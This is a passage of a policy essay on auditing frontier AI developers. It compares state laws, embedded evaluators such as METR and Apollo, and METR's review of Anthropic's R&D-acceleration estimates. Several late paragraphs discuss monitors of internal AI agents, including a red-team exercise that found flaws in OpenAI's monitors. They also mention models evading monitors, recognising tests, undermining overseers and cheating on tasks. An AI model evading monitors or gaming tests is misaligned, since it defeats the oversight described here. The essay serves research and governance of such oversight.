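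Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the programme but considers it well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

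| Regime | What somebody checks | Who picks the assessor | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Whether a framework exists, and after a suspected breach, whether the company followed it | No routine assessor | Nobody before release; the state can seek penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, with a state office that evaluates compliance | The state | Nobody before release; the state can seek penalties |
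| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the company follows its framework, every year from 2028 | The developer | Nobody before release; the state can seek penalties |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Documents, the quality system and the provider's own tests | Usually no outside assessor; otherwise the provider picks a notified body | The notified body, where the law requires one; authorities can act after sale |
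| METR at Anthropic | Internal evidence about risk | Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Training, models' behaviour, tests and monitoring, within agreed limits | OpenAI | Nobody outside OpenAI |

The voluntary arrangements examine models' behaviour most closely but give the evaluators no power to stop a release. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, mainly for this reason. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, works from a research centre that also hosts employees of AI companies, and has social ties that would probably disqualify a financial auditor.

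METR has partly conceded the point about its role. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older post, states that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR has some financial independence, having reported about $71 million in new funding commitments in August. But an evaluator that doesn't need a client's fee may still need the client's permission for access. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

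### How METR corrected a risk report

Two of METR's reviews show what outsiders can find when they check a developer's document against the evidence. The first concerned Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence for this and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence outside the report.

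The second review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

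The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models had plausibly crossed it by July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

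METR's broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on internal data and interviews. Bot Mutiny's summary reports that METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. The main benchmark index gave an estimate of 1.9, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An honest measurement can therefore leave a company unsure whether it has crossed its own threshold.

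Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that redactions made the work harder to check but defended them because the details could help other companies go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, by contrast, read the report and Anthropic's safety policy as showing that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

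The episode suggests that developers do not fully control what outsiders say about them. METR publicly disputed the wording of the August report, and McCandlish accepted many of its conclusions. METR did not run the unreleased models, but corrected the report mostly by reading better records, including the developer's private figures. Similar access would help an Illinois auditor even if the auditor never tested a model.

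Readers of METR's study still have to trust a credential, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. People without access can check METR's reputation, funding and disclosed conflicts, but not its conclusion. METR disclosed, for example, that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. EconoTimes reported a related point about embedded evaluators from Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

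### Proposals for graded audits and licensed verifiers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and co-authors (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels that would let outsiders compare how thorough audits are. The first level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the fourth is continuous verification that could detect deception by the company. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

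The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe a model is, so a thorough audit could find serious problems while a light one finds none. Buyers may still read "level 2" as a grade for the product, as they already misread management-system certificates. Publishing the auditor's findings next to the level would reduce this confusion. The proposal also identifies the risk that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and recommends standards that keep up with the technology.

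*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposed federal law, would require independent verification organisations to hold a licence to assess very large frontier developers, according to the July 2026 text published by Rep. Trahan's office. They would judge whether a company's framework, governance and risk monitoring are adequate, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the company follows the framework it wrote. Companies would gain much less from making vague promises if an assessor could call their framework inadequate.

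*Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2023), is an older defence of licensing private regulators. They suggest that governments set the outcomes they want and let licensed private firms compete to achieve them, since governments struggle to hire enough experts. One objection is that firms would compete by being lenient, as the payment system for credit ratings encouraged agencies to do. A government could prevent this by withdrawing licences from lax firms, but it would need some of those scarce experts to identify them. Repeating a few assessments a year would take far fewer experts than doing them all.

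Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, such as that training did not reward a model for undermining its overseers, and that evaluators try to verify or falsify each one. This kind of audit can show that a safety claim is false, which an audit of general procedures cannot do. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access and resources or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

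### What each view predicts

The three explanations of why gatekeepers rely on credentials lead to different expectations about frontier audits.

| What to watch | Credentials protect the approver | Credentials are a reasonable substitute | Sellers shape credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical audits and refusals | Rare for famous developers, more common for unknown ones with similar evidence; a burst after a scandal | A steady minority, mostly of developers that later have more incidents | Almost none; critical auditors lose clients |
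| Wording of frameworks | Converges on text that regulators have already accepted | Differs where risks differ; more detailed commitments go with fewer incidents | Fewer numbers, deadlines and testable promises in each revision |
| Choice of auditor | The best-known firms, whatever their record | Firms whose past reports proved accurate | Firms that demand little access |
| Cheaper, better tests | Little change until regulators or courts accept scores as a defence | A prompt shift towards testing | Developers publish tests they chose and resist those they did not |

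Few of these regimes allow anyone to refuse a model, so refusal rates will have to include critical audit reports and postponed releases. Illinois offers the clearest test because large developers there will have to be audited. Where bad sellers can choose not to apply, a very high pass rate is less alarming. Suppose ten companies undergo yearly audits and a careful auditor would find a serious breach in one audit in ten. The chance that every audit would be clean is 35% for the first year (0.9¹⁰) but only 4% for three years (0.9³⁰). A perfect record by early 2031 would therefore be fairly strong evidence of lenient auditing, unless the companies had become unusually careful. The evidence would be somewhat weaker than the 4% suggests, because a company's audits in successive years are not fully independent.

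Similar documents are weaker evidence, because companies will use the same headings just by following the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the three state laws use the same core template. Researchers should instead compare the commitments under those headings. They could count how many promises in each framework an outsider could find broken, and repeat the count after every annual update. If the number falls across the industry, sellers are probably writing credentials that they can't fail. A company may have a good reason to drop a promise, for instance because a test no longer distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones, but it should then replace the test.

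Some concentration among auditors is likely under all three views because few organisations have the expertise. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. What happens to an auditor after a critical report is more informative. OpenAI announced its agreement with METR eleven days after METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared, so criticising one developer did not stop METR from gaining access to another, although OpenAI and METR had presumably negotiated before the assessment came out. A better test will come when Anthropic and OpenAI decide whether to renew METR's access, and on what terms.

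The views differ most in what they predict about cheap tests. Gray Swan's tracker already gives buyers free figures on how often named models cheat. If cost was the only obstacle, buyers should soon start asking for these figures in their questionnaires. Cheating at ordinary tasks is not a catastrophe, but a gatekeeper that ignores free evidence about it is unlikely to pay for evidence about rarer failures.

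Different views can also be true of different people. Illinois officials may want protection while the developers shape the audits and the auditors try to measure something useful. The table is therefore most useful for comparing regimes. If sellers' influence is the main problem, New York's state-run office should produce more criticism than Illinois's developer-paid auditors, and otherwise about as much. New York's office could also produce less criticism because it has too few staff.

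### Where the comparison with devices and software breaks

Testing can show how often an AI scribe records the wrong drug, but it can't show directly that a catastrophe is rare enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model performs 100 million tasks a year and a regulator wants the yearly chance of a disaster to be below 1%. The chance per task must then be below one in ten billion. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 billion tasks without a disaster, or 300 years of normal use. The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble real use, but copies of one model share the same flaws, and models often recognize when they are probably being tested.

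This strengthens the argument for examining processes. Coglianese and Lazer favour rules about management where results are hard to measure, and in AI safety some results are impossible to measure in advance. A regulator may learn more from a careful account of who can stop a release than from another thousand harmless conversations with the model. However, regulators can't use results to check whether the process works either. Meat inspectors could compare *Salmonella* rates before and after the new rules, whereas ten years without a serious incident could follow either a poor frontier safety framework or a good one.

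Evaluators can still measure things that would have to go wrong first. They can test whether a model can help make a weapon at all, and test its safeguards by attacking them. If they plant 300 varied examples of misbehaviour and the company's monitors catch every one, the evaluators can be 95% confident that the monitors miss fewer than 1% of such cases. METR and the research group Redwood Research recently spent three weeks on an exercise of this general kind inside OpenAI. They found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, according to Bot Mutiny. No framework or certificate would have revealed those vulnerabilities. But the 1% figure applies only to misbehaviour like the planted examples, and a capable model trying to evade the monitors would look for other ways to misbehave.

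A frontier model may also pose risks before release, because the company that trained it may already be using it to write code and run experiments. A faulty scanner harms nobody until a hospital uses it, so a regulator can protect patients by controlling sales. Approving a model at release would come too late to prevent harm from its use inside the company, which is why Apollo wants evaluators present during training. Their presence makes audits more intrusive, and AI developers have a stronger reason for secrecy than device makers do. Publishing a scanner's sensitivity doesn't help a rival build one, but Anthropic argues that publishing details of its research process would help its rivals.

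Device regulators can also rely on a predicate, because a new scanner that resembles an old one probably has similar risks. For frontier models, this argument works mainly when the new model is less capable than the old one. If a model can't automate a field of research, a less capable model from the same company probably can't either, and the February risk report relied on this reasoning. The safety record of an old model offers much less reassurance about a more capable successor. A rule that approved each model because it was only slightly more capable than the last could eventually approve a dangerous one.

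The blame view also predicts that officials will enforce deadlines and paperwork more consistently than they question a developer's reasoning about extreme risks. An official who holds a post for three years and faces a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe has about a 0.3% chance of having to answer for one, but a far higher chance of having to explain a late report or a missing signature. Penalties don't correct this, because a developer can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. Incidents short of catastrophe are the best remaining source of feedback, and all three state laws require developers to report some of them. If auditors compared those incidents with what developers had promised to prevent in their audited frameworks, they could learn whether better audits go with fewer failures long before a disaster happened.
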